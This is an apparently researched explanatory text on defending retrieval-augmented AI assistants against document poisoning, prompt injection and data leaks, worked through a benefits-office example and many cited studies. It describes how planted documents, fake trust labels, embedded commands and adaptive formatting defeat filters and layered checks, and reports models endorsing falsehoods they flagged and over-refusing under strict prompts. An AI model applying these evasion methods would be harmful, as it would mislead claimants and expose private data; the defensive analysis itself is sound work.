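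The attack still succeeded almost half the time, even though every label was correct. The labels were correct because the experimenters knew which texts they had planted, an advantage an office would not have. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, with scores of 10 for Wikipedia text and 1 for planted text, as an ideal case to measure the best possible performance. It tests scores from a model separately. An attacker can also write "trustworthiness 5/5" into a planted document, so the software should print its labels outside the chunk's text and remove any imitation labels from that text.

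*Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that models sometimes acted on false information they had explicitly distrusted, and that lowering their trust in it did not necessarily stop them. Warnings can also reduce trust in genuine texts. With Gemma-2-27B, even an unrelated message lowered the model's credibility ratings of false items by 0.19 and of genuine ones by 0.30. With a small Llama model, longer warnings raised the ratings of false items.

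A defence in the prompt can make an attack more effective. In three of four settings in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), more answers endorsed the attacker's claim with a prompt-based defence than with none. In the setting with the largest difference, 61 out of 100 answers endorsed the claim with the defence, compared with 35 without it. An office that uses labels or warnings should test them on its own model, both with and without planted text.

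### Whether documents override the model's memory

Many RAG prompts tell the model to answer only from the documents. This prevents it from inventing facts or using outdated ones, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat a planted falsehood that it could have recognised. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured this risk on fifteen systems. They first asked each model a question without documents. They then gave it a passage in which they had altered one statement to support a particular wrong answer, and calculated

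misleading rate = (answers that switch to the wrong one) / (questions answered correctly without documents)

Each model received the altered passage with two kinds of instruction. The strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while the soft one let it override them with its own knowledge. In one case, the correct answer was the game series *Tomb Raider*, but the altered passage supported *Uncharted*. The model kept the correct answer under the soft instruction and switched to *Uncharted* under the strict one.

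The table gives average misleading rates on one set of trivia questions, with the altered statement near the beginning of the passage.

| Systems | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.3% | 8.6% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 34.5% | 22.9% |
| Four models trained to search | 47.7% | 36.9% |

Across three datasets and all positions in the passage, the strict instruction raised the rate at which the altered statement misled models by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average. The statement misled models most often when it came near the end of the passage. With unaltered passages, accuracy was almost the same under both instructions, so the strict one had no visible benefit to offset the added errors.

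The misleading rate in this test covers only questions that the model can already answer, but the benefits office's housing supplement changes every year. A model trained last year may have learned £104, and a soft instruction would let it answer with that figure instead of the £112 in notice A. Zhou and colleagues also checked, with two small models, whether strictness corrected more of the models' own mistakes, and found no clear difference. However, their questions were not about recently changed facts, where strictness should help most.

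As a sensible compromise, the office could make the instruction depend on the source, telling the model that a signed notice overrides its memory but a forum post doesn't. Zhou and colleagues did not test such a mixed instruction.

### Retrieved text as evidence, not instruction

Developers often put markers around the retrieved chunks and tell the model to treat everything between them as evidence, never as a command. The model still receives the markers, the chunks and the office's instructions as one sequence of text, so it may follow a command inside a chunk despite the instruction to ignore it. EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot, depended on this weakness.

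One document with a planted command can greatly reduce the accuracy of an undefended system. *ReliabilityRAG* tested questions about recent news with ten documents per prompt. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 64% correctly without an attack, 49% when the planted document came first and 12% when it came last. GPT-4o-mini fell from 77% to 49% when the planted document came first and to 64% when it came last, so which position does more harm depends on the model. Both models are old, and current ones may resist simple commands better.

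A ban on following commands also doesn't protect against a false statement that contains no command. According to *TriShieldRAG*, the single-document attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* remains largely effective when the prompt includes a protective instruction. One version of that attack presents the false claim as a correction of an earlier view. Liang and colleagues similarly stated that the false relation came after the true one, and leaving out that detail lowered their attack's success rate by an average of 18.3 percentage points. The office should therefore use the dates in its own records to tell the model which notice is current, and tell it to disregard any claim in a notice's text that the notice is newer.

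Code can limit what a planted command achieves even if the model follows it. An assistant that answers questions about benefit rates does not need to send email, search mailboxes or open web addresses. If developers give it none of those tools, and software removes links to unapproved sites from its answers, an attacker can still corrupt an answer but has no easy way to send data out.

### A separate answer from each passage

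When all the retrieved passages share one prompt, a single planted passage can affect how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which avoids this by asking the model the question once for each passage, or small group of passages. A planted passage can then corrupt only one of the answers that the system combines.

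This isolation gives a mathematical guarantee, which is easiest to see for a vote on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and an attacker can add at most k′. The added passages push out those at the bottom of the ranking, so the top k − k′ genuine passages remain. Let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer among those remaining passages, and v₂ the number for the runner-up. The leading answer must win if

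v₁ − v₂ > k′

because the attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up.

With five passages about the housing supplement, the vote works out as follows.

| Answers from the remaining genuine passages | Planted passages | Margin | Is £112 certain to win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £112, £112, £112, £104 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Yes, 2 > 1 |
| £112, £112, £104, "I don't know" | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | No |
| £112, £112, £112 | 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 | Yes, 3 > 2 |
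| £112, £112, £104 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | No |

In the top row, the attacker does best by voting for last year's £104, and still loses three votes to two. In the next row, the same vote produces a tie.

Ordinary answers are harder to count, because "£112" and "It is £112 a week" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues extract keywords from each answer and count each keyword once per answer. When ten passages all yield an answer, their standard settings drop any keyword found in only one answer, including one found only in the planted answer. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each passage separately.

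With Mistral-7B and one planted passage among ten, the defence guaranteed a correct answer to 71% of multiple-choice questions, whatever the passage contained. For questions with short written answers, the guaranteed share was between 26% and 38%. Real attacks did less damage than these worst-case figures allow. Under one attack with planted commands, accuracy on short answers about recent news was 5% without the defence and 72% with its keyword version.

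With RobustRAG, answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The keyword version also loses detail in longer texts, and the quality score for short biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. *ReliabilityRAG*, which shares some researchers with RobustRAG, measured the losses again with GPT-4o-mini. Without any attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on news questions from 77% to 71% and the biography score from 81 to 61.2.

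Calculating the guarantee requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages, so a developer can measure how often the defence holds on test questions but can't certify an answer to a claimant. The guarantee also no longer holds when half the passages are planted. *Prevented is Not Protected* found that most successful PoisonedRAG attacks still worked with just one of the planted passages. Isolation limits such a passage to one vote, but an attacker who plants five passages still gets five votes.

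Questions that need several documents cause another problem. If one notice gives the rate and another explains who qualifies, neither is enough on its own to tell a claimant what she will receive. Grouping passages helps but leaves fewer votes. One version of RobustRAG lost 7 percentage points of accuracy on news questions without grouping. With groups of three it lost none, but its guarantee was weaker.

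### Keeping the documents that agree

RobustRAG gives the ministry and a forum user the same vote. *ReliabilityRAG* uses the order of the documents as well, and keeps whole documents instead of keywords. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately. The system drops documents that yield "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks a contradiction if it puts the probability of one above 0.5.
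3. The system finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions between them. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model reads the documents in that set together and writes the final answer.

In the paper's example, an attacker controls two of five documents. Two sets of three documents, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, contain no contradictions. The system keeps {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5.

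This method lost little accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, it answered 76% of the news questions correctly when there was no attack, while the undefended system answered 77% correctly. When the top document contained a planted command, the method answered 70% correctly and the undefended system 49%. It also preserved the quality of biographies, which the keyword method had reduced. With Mistral-7B, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

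For larger sets, the system draws 20 random samples of two documents each, choosing higher-ranked documents more often, and compares the answers from these samples. With 50 documents, a planted document reached the final set for 0.8% of questions when it was at the bottom of the ranking and 61.4% when it was at the top. The method therefore protects best when attackers can't easily get a high rank. This is a reasonable assumption for a web search engine, but not for a ranking by similarity alone, where an attacker can put a planted document first by copying the question into it.

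The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, in which the planted document makes the model answer "A or B", where A is true and B is false. Such an answer rarely counts as a contradiction of "A". The attack got the top-ranked document into the final set more often, for 72.4% of questions, but accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose A when it read the documents together. The researchers did not test another possible attack, in which a document gives a harmless answer when read alone and a false one when read with others.

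For the benefits office, the main weakness is that reliability only breaks ties. If A and a council page give £112 and three forum posts give £140, the three posts form the larger set and A is discarded. *ReliabilityRAG* suggests choosing the set with the greatest total weight as a possible improvement. With trust scores of 0.95 for A, 0.80 for the council page and 0.40 for each post, A and the council page would total 1.75 and the three posts 1.20. Five posts would total 2.00 and be chosen instead, so the office would still need to exclude forum posts from questions about rates before comparing documents.

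### An answering model that never reads the documents

Under ReliabilityRAG, the final model still reads the original text of the documents that pass. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, remove this contact. Their system divides the work among four components, each using a language model for a narrower task or with access to less information:

- The Extractor reads the documents and turns them into claim cards, each with one factual statement and its source.
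- The Auditor compares the cards and rejects risky claims.
- The Gate decides whether the remaining claims answer the question, fall short of an answer or conflict.
- The Synthesizer writes the answer from approved claims only.

A persuasive paragraph in post B would become a bare claim that the supplement is £140. The Auditor then calculates the claim's risk:

R = I · (1 − S)

S is the share of claims about the same thing, from other documents, that agree with a given claim. I measures how much the answer would change without that claim. The Auditor rejects claims with R above 0.65. Suppose a council page, a charity's leaflet and A all give £112, B gives £140, and I is 0.8 for each claim. B's claim has S = 0 and R = 0.8, so the Auditor rejects it. A's claim has S = 2/3 and R = 0.27, so it passes.

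The formula does not account for who made the claim. If the ministry raises the rate to £118 mid-year, the new notice has no support yet, and its claim gets the same R of 0.8 as the forum post's. If three planted posts agree on £140 and only A gives £112, the posts pass and A fails. Yu and colleagues propose adding provenance to the audit, which would help in both cases.

Across five datasets, attacks succeeded on 2.1% of questions with Cordon-MAS, compared with 27.5% without a defence and 14.3% with RobustRAG. On two of the datasets, the researchers also tested defences that only changed the prompts.

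| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Instruction to check for contradictions and ignore suspicious text | 24% |
| Separate prompt that first judges whether the documents are dangerous | 10% |
| Cordon-MAS | 0% |

When told to check for contradictions, the model sometimes noted a conflict in its reasoning and endorsed the false claim anyway. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model can't inspect planted text without being influenced by it, so the only fully effective defense is to keep the text away from the answering model. But their results suggest that most of the protection comes from comparing claims. When they removed the Auditor in another set of runs, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 41%, although the answering model still saw only claim cards. An attacker can exploit the comparison with several documents that agree, and such coordinated claims got through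 the whole system in 63.3% of tests.

The results also vary with the sample of questions. On one dataset of scientific claims, the attack success rate was 2.0% with one sample and 26.5% with another.

Cordon-MAS costs 2.8 times as much per question as an undefended system and takes 2.2 times as long. It also answered only 60% of questions when nobody was attacking, and 40% on the dataset where answers depend on several documents. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system, but gave wrong answers to only about 11%, compared with 47%. For a claimant who can ring a caseworker instead, a refusal is much less harmful than being told the wrong rate, so the office might accept this trade-off.

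### What an answer may repeat

Besides deciding which claims the model should rely on, the office must decide which true statements the answer may contain. Permission to retrieve a document doesn't mean that everything in it may appear in the answer. For example, the caseworker may read all of document C and might ask the assistant to write to the claimant's landlord, confirming that his tenant receives the supplement. The access check correctly lets the assistant use C because the caseworker is the user, but the landlord will read the letter, and he has no right to see the claimant's medical report or income.

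The rule for the letter therefore needs the recipient as well as the user:

fields allowed in the answer = fields the user may see ∩ fields the recipient may see

The ∩ sign means that a field must be on both lists. The same distinction applies to text under licence. An office's contract for a legal commentary might let every caseworker read it and quote a few sentences, but not copy a chapter into a letter. The office could store that limit with each chunk and use software to count how many consecutive words of the chunk appear in the answer.

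Redaction, which means removing protected details from a text, works best for values that the office stores in separate fields. If the case system records an income of £925, code can search an answer for "925" and delete it, but the same search would miss "a little over nine hundred pounds". Liu and colleagues' filter on copied text had the same weakness. Removing the protected fields before building the prompt is more reliable because the model never receives those values and so can't paraphrase them.

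Sometimes an answer depends on a value that it must not reveal. If the landlord needs to know whether his tenant's income is under a £1,000 limit, code can make the comparison and give the model only the words "under the limit". The office must set the limit itself, because someone who can choose it can halve the possible range with each question, and needs only six questions to narrow an income between £0 and £2,000 to a band of less than £50.

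### Citations and conflicting sources

Software can check an answer's citations before a reader does. The office can give each chunk an identifier and require the model to cite one after every factual sentence. Code can then confirm that the cited chunk was in the prompt, that its source is acceptable for the subject and that any figure in the sentence also appears in the chunk. This check would catch an answer that gives "£121" and cites A, but it would miss one that gives "£104" and cites last year's notice, D, unless the code also compares dates. It would also reject the true statement that four weeks' supplement comes to £448, because that figure isn't in A.

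A correct citation shows only that the source contains the claim. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the undefended system endorsed a false claim and accurately cited the planted document. The rule about acceptable sources is therefore the most important part of the check. For a question about rates, the code could accept only a signed notice that is in force.

Checking the meaning of a sentence requires a language model, and the results can be poor. In the building-regulations study, a smaller model tested each sentence against its cited evidence. This check stopped many attacks but reduced correct answers on unattacked questions from 89.7% to 15.4%. A model may also fail to correct a problem after finding it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) found that web-search agents verified claims about equally often at different levels of attack,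 but often failed to revise their answers. A checker should therefore be able to block a sentence, not just report problems to the model that wrote it.

When sources conflict, the assistant's response should depend on which sources they are. If A and B disagree, it should answer from A. If two signed notices for the same period give different rates, it should show both figures without choosing between them and refer the claimant to a caseworker. If the assistant refused to answer after any contradiction, a forum user could silence it by posting a wrong rate. With the contradiction-checking prompt in the Cordon-MAS experiments, the model similarly replied "I don't know" to 82% of the attacked questions, sometimes even when good evidence was available.

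### Choosing between an instruction and code

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tests software and an instruction as defences against planted documents that contain true statements but all argue for the same side, so a check for falsehoods wouldn't catch them. With 18.9% of the collection planted, answers leaned towards the attacker's side by 0.373 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Software that balanced the evidence before the model read it reduced this to 0.153, and adding an instruction reduced it to 0.024. Most of the improvement came from the software. The instruction seems to have helped too, although the uncertainty ranges for 0.153 and 0.024 overlap.

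The office's own policies divide as follows.

| Policy | As an instruction | As a rule in code | What the code would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take rates from the ministry | "Rely on signed notices" | Put only signed notices in force into prompts about rates | A signed notice with a wrong figure |
| Ignore commands in documents | "Treat documents as evidence" | Give the model no tools for sending data | False claims without commands |
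| Cite every figure | "Cite your sources" | Block any figure missing from the cited chunk | A misread figure that does appear there |
| Keep health details out of letters | "Don't mention health" | Remove the medical fields before building the prompt | Health details in a caseworker's free-text notes |
| Don't choose between conflicting notices | "Point out disagreements" | Compare the stored rates for the same period | Conflicts in wording |

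The code in each row relies on something the office has already recorded, such as a signature, a date, a field or a figure. Where there is no such record, as with a health problem mentioned in passing in a caseworker's notes, the office must rely on a model's judgement. If a letter is going outside the office, the caseworker should read the draft before it is sent.

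## Whether several layers protect better than one

The benefits office can check a document's source when it arrives, rank it by trust when somebody asks a question, and check the answer before a claimant reads it. Each check misses some attacks, so security engineers usually combine them, a practice known as defence in depth. An attack then has to get past every check, but this helps less if the checks miss the same attacks.

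### When the chances multiply

Suppose each of three checks lets through 20% of poisoned documents. If the checks fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Without independence, the calculation needs conditional probabilities:

P(passes all) = P(passes 1) × P(passes 2 | passed 1) × P(passes 3 | passed 1 and 2)

The vertical bar means "given that". If 80% of poisoned documents are clumsy and fail every check, while the other 20% are well written and pass every check, then each check still lets through 20%, and so do all three together.

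Even a small shared weakness makes a large difference. Suppose 5% of attacks use a trick that defeats all three checks, and the checks fail independently on the rest. To let through 20% overall, each check must let through about 15.8% of the rest. The share that gets past all three is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054

This is nearly seven times the 0.8% expected if the checks failed independently. An attacker who discovers the trick will also use it every time, and the second and third checks add no protection against that attacker.

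A check counts as a layer only against attacks that it could stop. Forum post B is public, so the access filter will always let it through, however well the filter protects the claimant's file. Wrongful rejections also accumulate across layers. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of good documents, and their errors are independent, together they reject 14% (1 − 0.95³).

A rough test of the multiplication is possible with He's study of building regulations. Out of 216 attempts, the attack succeeded 34 times with no defence, 5 times with the manifest filter alone and 10 times with the check on answers alone. If the two defences failed independently, about 1.5 attempts should have succeeded with both on (34 × 5/34 × 10/34). None did, which is consistent with independence but only weak evidence for it, because when 1.5 successes are expected, zero will occur by chance more than a fifth of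 the time. Independence is plausible because the filter consulted a list of official files, while the other check compared the answer with its evidence. Adding the check on answers to the filter stopped the last five attacks, but it also caused the many refusals described earlier.

### Three checks against a fixed attack

Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur designed a system around the argument for layers and then tried to defeat it. *TriShieldRAG*, their July 2026 paper, describes one check at each stage:

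- At ingestion, software gives each document a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on repeated words and on surface patterns found in known poisoned texts. It blocks a document that scores 0.5 or more.
- At retrieval, the system drops documents with a low trust score, the sum of provenance, agreement and relevance described earlier.
- At generation, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and the small Llama 3.2) answer from the same documents, and at least two must agree. If all three differ, the system discards the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and accepts the result of a second vote.

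The researchers reused the PoisonedRAG test on Natural Questions, with the same 2.68 million passages, 100 questions and five poisoned texts per question. The system again retrieved five documents for each question. The attack success rate was 79% without a defence and 1% with all three checks.

The ingestion check accounted for essentially all of this improvement. It blocked the poisoned texts for 99 of the 100 questions, which left almost nothing for the later checks to block. A single surface pattern gave every poisoned text a score of exactly 0.5, and the system blocked them only because its rule was "0.5 or more" instead of "more than 0.5". A third detector, for unusual embeddings, never ran because the software didn't compute the average embedding it needed for comparison.

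### After the attacker adapts

The researchers then simulated an attacker who had read how the ingestion check works. They changed only the documents' formatting, not the false passages, and didn't optimise anything or use the retriever. All 500 documents passed the ingestion check, with scores between 0.10 and 0.31.

The table gives attack success rates for both versions of the attack. The middle row for each dataset shows the results for a pair of older filters, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for duplicates.

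| Dataset | Defence | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | Older filters | 77% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | Three checks | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | Older filters | 85% | 85% |
| HotpotQA | Three checks | 10% | 85% |

On Natural Questions, the adapted attack worked better with the defence than without it. Its success rate with the defence varied by less than a percentage point between runs, so random variation in the models' sampled answers is unlikely to explain the difference. On HotpotQA, the defence made no measurable difference. The researchers therefore call the defence harmful only for Natural Questions.

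The comparison of 62% with 56% covers only the adapted documents, but an attacker would choose the best version for each system, which is the original (79%) without the defence and the adapted one (62%) with it. By that measure, the defence lowered the attacker's best result by 17 points on Natural Questions and by 4 on HotpotQA. All of this benefit came from the ingestion check, which forced the attacker to give up a more effective format. The researchers didn't test the ingestion check alone, but the adapted documents would have passed it and met no further defence. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions should therefore have been about 56%, so one layer would probably have protected better than three on that dataset.

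The adapted attack was also mild. An attacker who optimised the text against the retriever, or wrote new passages to suit the defence, would presumably do better.

### Why the later checks failed together

The trust score and the panel of models both depend on the same five retrieved documents, so planted texts that dominate those five affect both checks.

The trust score's agreement term begins to favour planted texts once their share of the retrieved documents, ρ, passes the turning point mentioned earlier. The table sets its exact value beside the average agreement among genuine documents:

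| Dataset | Turning point for ρ | Average agreement among genuine documents |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.214 | 0.563 |
| HotpotQA | 0.251 | 0.521 |
| MS MARCO | 0.558 | 0.659 |

The agreement term counts the words that documents share. Planted texts for one question all support the same false claim, so they share more words than passages that different people wrote about the subject, and they can dominate the count while they are still a minority. The genuine passages in MS MARCO already resemble each other because they are short web extracts full of stock phrases, which probably explains the higher turning point.

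The researchers tried to predict the turning point from the average overlap among genuine texts, σ_c, and among planted texts, σ_p:

ρ* ≈ σ_c / (σ_p + σ_c)

Before measuring MS MARCO, they predicted a turning point below 0.214. They measured 0.558 and withdrew the formula. On Natural Questions, two halves of the questions gave 0.209 and 0.219, so the measurement is stable within one collection. An office that relies on agreement between documents would have to measure the turning point on its own collection.

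In another experiment, the researchers chose the five documents themselves so they could vary exactly how many were planted. They used Natural Questions and the adapted texts.

| Planted texts out of five | Attack success rate | Agreement between models | Questions on which the second search discarded a genuine document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
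| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when every document was false. The table also shows high agreement when every document was genuine and lower agreement when the two kinds were mixed, so agreement measures whether the documents are consistent with each other. *TriShieldRAG* describes agreement as anti-correlated with correctness, which doesn't match this pattern. A rule that accepts an answer when two of three models agree can't distinguish five genuine documents from five false ones. Although the companies had trained their models separately, the models' errors weren't independent, because all three read the same text.

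The researchers attribute the extra six points on Natural Questions to the second search. They argue that once planted texts have higher trust scores, the system discards the genuine document as the least trusted. The last column doesn't fit this explanation well. The second search never discarded a genuine document when there were three or four planted texts. It did so most often when there was no attack, because the three models had worded the same fact differently. The vote may explain more of the gap, since on several questions the two smaller models outvoted Claude when it gave the correct answer or pointed out that the documents conflicted.

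The Jodhpur researchers conclude that independence comes from isolating the passages, as RobustRAG does, rather than from mixing vendors. Isolation still fails if all five passages are planted.

A layer adds more protection when it uses evidence that the attacker's text can't change. For the benefits office, that evidence is the ministry's signature, the dates in its own records and the list of a caseworker's open cases. The researchers similarly propose checking sources before measuring agreement, limiting how many retrieved documents may come from one source, and using cryptography to protect source labels from forgery.

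A wrong label can also defeat several layers at once. If the office's ingestion software wrongly marks B as a ministry notice, the ranking promotes it, the prompt presents it as official and the citation check accepts it. The office could guard against this by having the citation check verify the ministry's signature again instead of reading the stored label.

### A second search for evidence

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a related weakness. Many defences look for features shared by one kind of poisoned text, such as embeddings that lie close together, and an attacker can avoid forming such a group by mixing methods.

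Their test therefore combines three existing attacks: PoisonedRAG; AuthChain, which adds false signs of authority; and a third, which adjusts sentences so that the retriever ranks them higher. Each question has up to five planted texts that support the same false answer, and the software picks the attack for each text separately. If the three attacks are equally likely, a set of five texts will all use the same one for only about one question in 81.

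ShieldRAG is designed to avoid relying on the first set of retrieved documents. It discards those that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question, then prompts the model to answer from each remaining document separately. For the housing supplement, notice A would yield £112 and forum post B £140. The system rewrites the question once for each candidate answer and searches again, leaving out the documents that produced those answers. A model removes conflicting and unsupported claims from the new documents, and the final answer draws on what is left and on the model's own knowledge.

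This makes the system less dependent on one search, but both searches use the same collection. If an attacker has planted more texts than the first search returned, the second may return some of the rest, especially if the question has been rewritten around £140. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the second set can also contain poisoned text.

The design has a particular disadvantage for the benefits office because it leaves A out of the second search once A has produced a candidate. The final model therefore never receives the one document with authority over the rate, and has to rely on other pages that repeat the £112 or on its memory, which may hold last year's £104. The method suits questions that many independent pages answer, like those in the trivia-style datasets researchers usually test it on.

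Wei and colleagues report that ShieldRAG is competitive with other defences in robustness against both single and mixed attacks. Mixing attacks makes the test harder, but the three methods used were already known. The results therefore don't show how well ShieldRAG would resist an attacker who adapts to it, for instance by writing texts whose overlap with the question falls within the permitted range.

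### Why results from different defences can't be combined

Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers on RAG defences and found that nearly all reported success on their own measure. Among studies that measured access control, detection of a document's use, or resistance to manipulation such as poisoning, between 94% and 96% reported a net improvement. The share was 88% for studies that measured copying of protected text and 50% for those that measured leaks of personal details such as phone numbers.

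The survey also records how often an adaptive attacker recovered the protected information. This happened in 38% of the studies on copying and 33% of those on personal details, though these two groups contain only 14 papers. The figure was 4% for access control and zero for resistance to manipulation. The zero is weak evidence that defences against poisoning are the strongest, because most of the studies used only attacks that didn't adapt. The measure also hardly applies to these defences, since they have no secret for an attacker to recover. For example, the adapted attack on the three checks at Jodhpur completely defeated a poisoning defence but revealed no private information.

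Averaging results across these groups is meaningless. The original attack on the Jodhpur system succeeded on 1% of questions, Sibo Liu's access filter let forbidden items into 0% of prompts, and the attacker in the survey's own experiment recovered 48.3% of hidden facts. The average is 16.4%, but these are percentages of different things, and the attackers had different aims and abilities.

A defence can also improve one measure without affecting another. Liu and colleagues cite a method of encrypting embeddings that makes it harder to reconstruct the original text from them. The reconstructions' score on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 83 to 12. The method doesn't protect the same document if the model quotes it in an answer. Another defence, which dropped passages according to their distance from the question, reduced copying but also lowered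 the answers' overlap with the reference answers from 0.39 to 0.13.

Even on the right measure, a good result may hold only under narrow conditions. One filter blocked English requests for protected text but leaked on 7.5% of requests in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. In a test on clinical notes, the attack recovered almost nothing even from the unprotected system, because the attack's software couldn't handle medical language. A low leak rate with the defence on would therefore not show that the defence worked.

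The benefits office should record at least three results separately: how often claimants get a wrong rate, how often anything from document C reaches the wrong person, and how often the assistant fails to answer a question it should have answered. Giving fewer wrong rates can't compensate for leaking document C.

### Official guidance

On 17 November 2026, the French government's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, a guide devoted to RAG. The guide covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, along with the risks in how a system accesses, selects and uses outside sources. ANSSI warns that attackers already use some of the published attacks.

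This scope is wider than that of ANSSI's general 2024 guide, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, which left out data quality and privacy. For the benefits office, the older guide would cover neither the wrong rate in B nor the personal details in C.

Availability matters in layered systems because every added check can reject good evidence or block an answer. The second search in the Jodhpur system discarded a genuine document on 11 of 100 questions when there was no attack. An attacker could try to trigger such checks to disrupt the service.

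Ammann and colleagues cover the whole pipeline, from preparing and storing the data to connecting it to the language model. They pair each risk with countermeasures and combine these with general security standards. These standards are necessary because an attacker with a stolen administrator's password can bypass any number of checks on documents.

*Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), from DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, governs AI-assisted programming in government. One of its mandatory rules, that security must never rest solely on instructions given to the AI, also applies well to retrieval-augmented generation.

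### Testing the benefits office's system

The office can run its tests on a copy of the system that contains A, B, D and an invented version of C, so no real claimant's data is at risk. It should test each stage separately before testing them together, because a strong early check can hide a weak later one, as it did at Jodhpur.

**Ingestion.** A tester submits documents for which the office has already written down the correct decision.

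| Document | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| A, unaltered | Admit |
| A, with the rate changed after signing | Reject |
| D, resubmitted as this year's notice | Refuse as current, keep for questions about last year |
| B | Keep marked as unauthenticated |
| C | Admit with its access rule attached |
| Genuine signed notice of a rise to £118 | Quarantine, then release the same day |
| Signed notice with an insider's false £121 | Quarantine, then reject |

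The software can't distinguish the last two, so they test the reviewer. The office should count wrong admissions and wrong rejections separately, because otherwise a system that rejects everything would get a perfect security score. The office should also record how long the genuine notice is delayed.

To test retrieval, the tester asks for this year's rate, last year's rate and the claimant's income as a member of the public, then as C's current caseworker, then as a former caseworker who lost access that morning. The software keeps separate logs of the chunks the search returns, the chunks sent to any outside reranker and the chunks in the final prompt. C may appear in the first log if the office filters after the search, but it may reach the other two only when the current caseworker asks. If it doesn't reach them then, the filter is too strict. A should supply this year's rate and D last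 year's. The tester then adds reworded copies of B until A drops out of the prompt or the planned number of copies runs out.

To test generation, the tester bypasses the search and puts chosen passages straight into the prompt, which holds five, as in the Jodhpur experiment. The tester starts with A and four harmless passages, then replaces those four one at a time with reworded copies of B. The office records correct answers, wrong answers and refusals at each step. Its rules should normally keep B out of the prompt for questions about rates, so this test measures what happens when those rules fail. The tester also separately requests letters to the claimant's landlord and checks that none mentions her income or health.

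The number of attempts limits what the office can conclude. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 attempts and 1% for 300. Asking one question 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent attempts.

The test of all stages together uses an outside attacker who has read every rule. The attacker may submit documents through public channels, ask questions, read the answers and revise the attack. One goal is to make the assistant quote £140. Another is to obtain any detail from C, including by planting a document that the assistant reads while working for the caseworker, as in EchoLeak.

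The office repeats the exercise with different checks switched on. Let s₀ be the attack success rate without the two checks under study, and s₁ and s₂ the rates with one of them on. If the checks fail independently, the rate with both should be about

s₁ × s₂ / s₀

With s₀ = 80% and s₁ = s₂ = 20%, the expected rate is 5%. A measured rate near 5% would justify keeping both checks, if the assistant still answers enough ordinary questions. A rate near 20% would mean the second check adds cost and refusals but almost no protection. The tester needs to adapt the attack to each combination of checks and report the attack's best result, because documents written for one combination can make another look far stronger than it is. The office should repeat the test after changing the model, the index or the way it splits documents into chunks.
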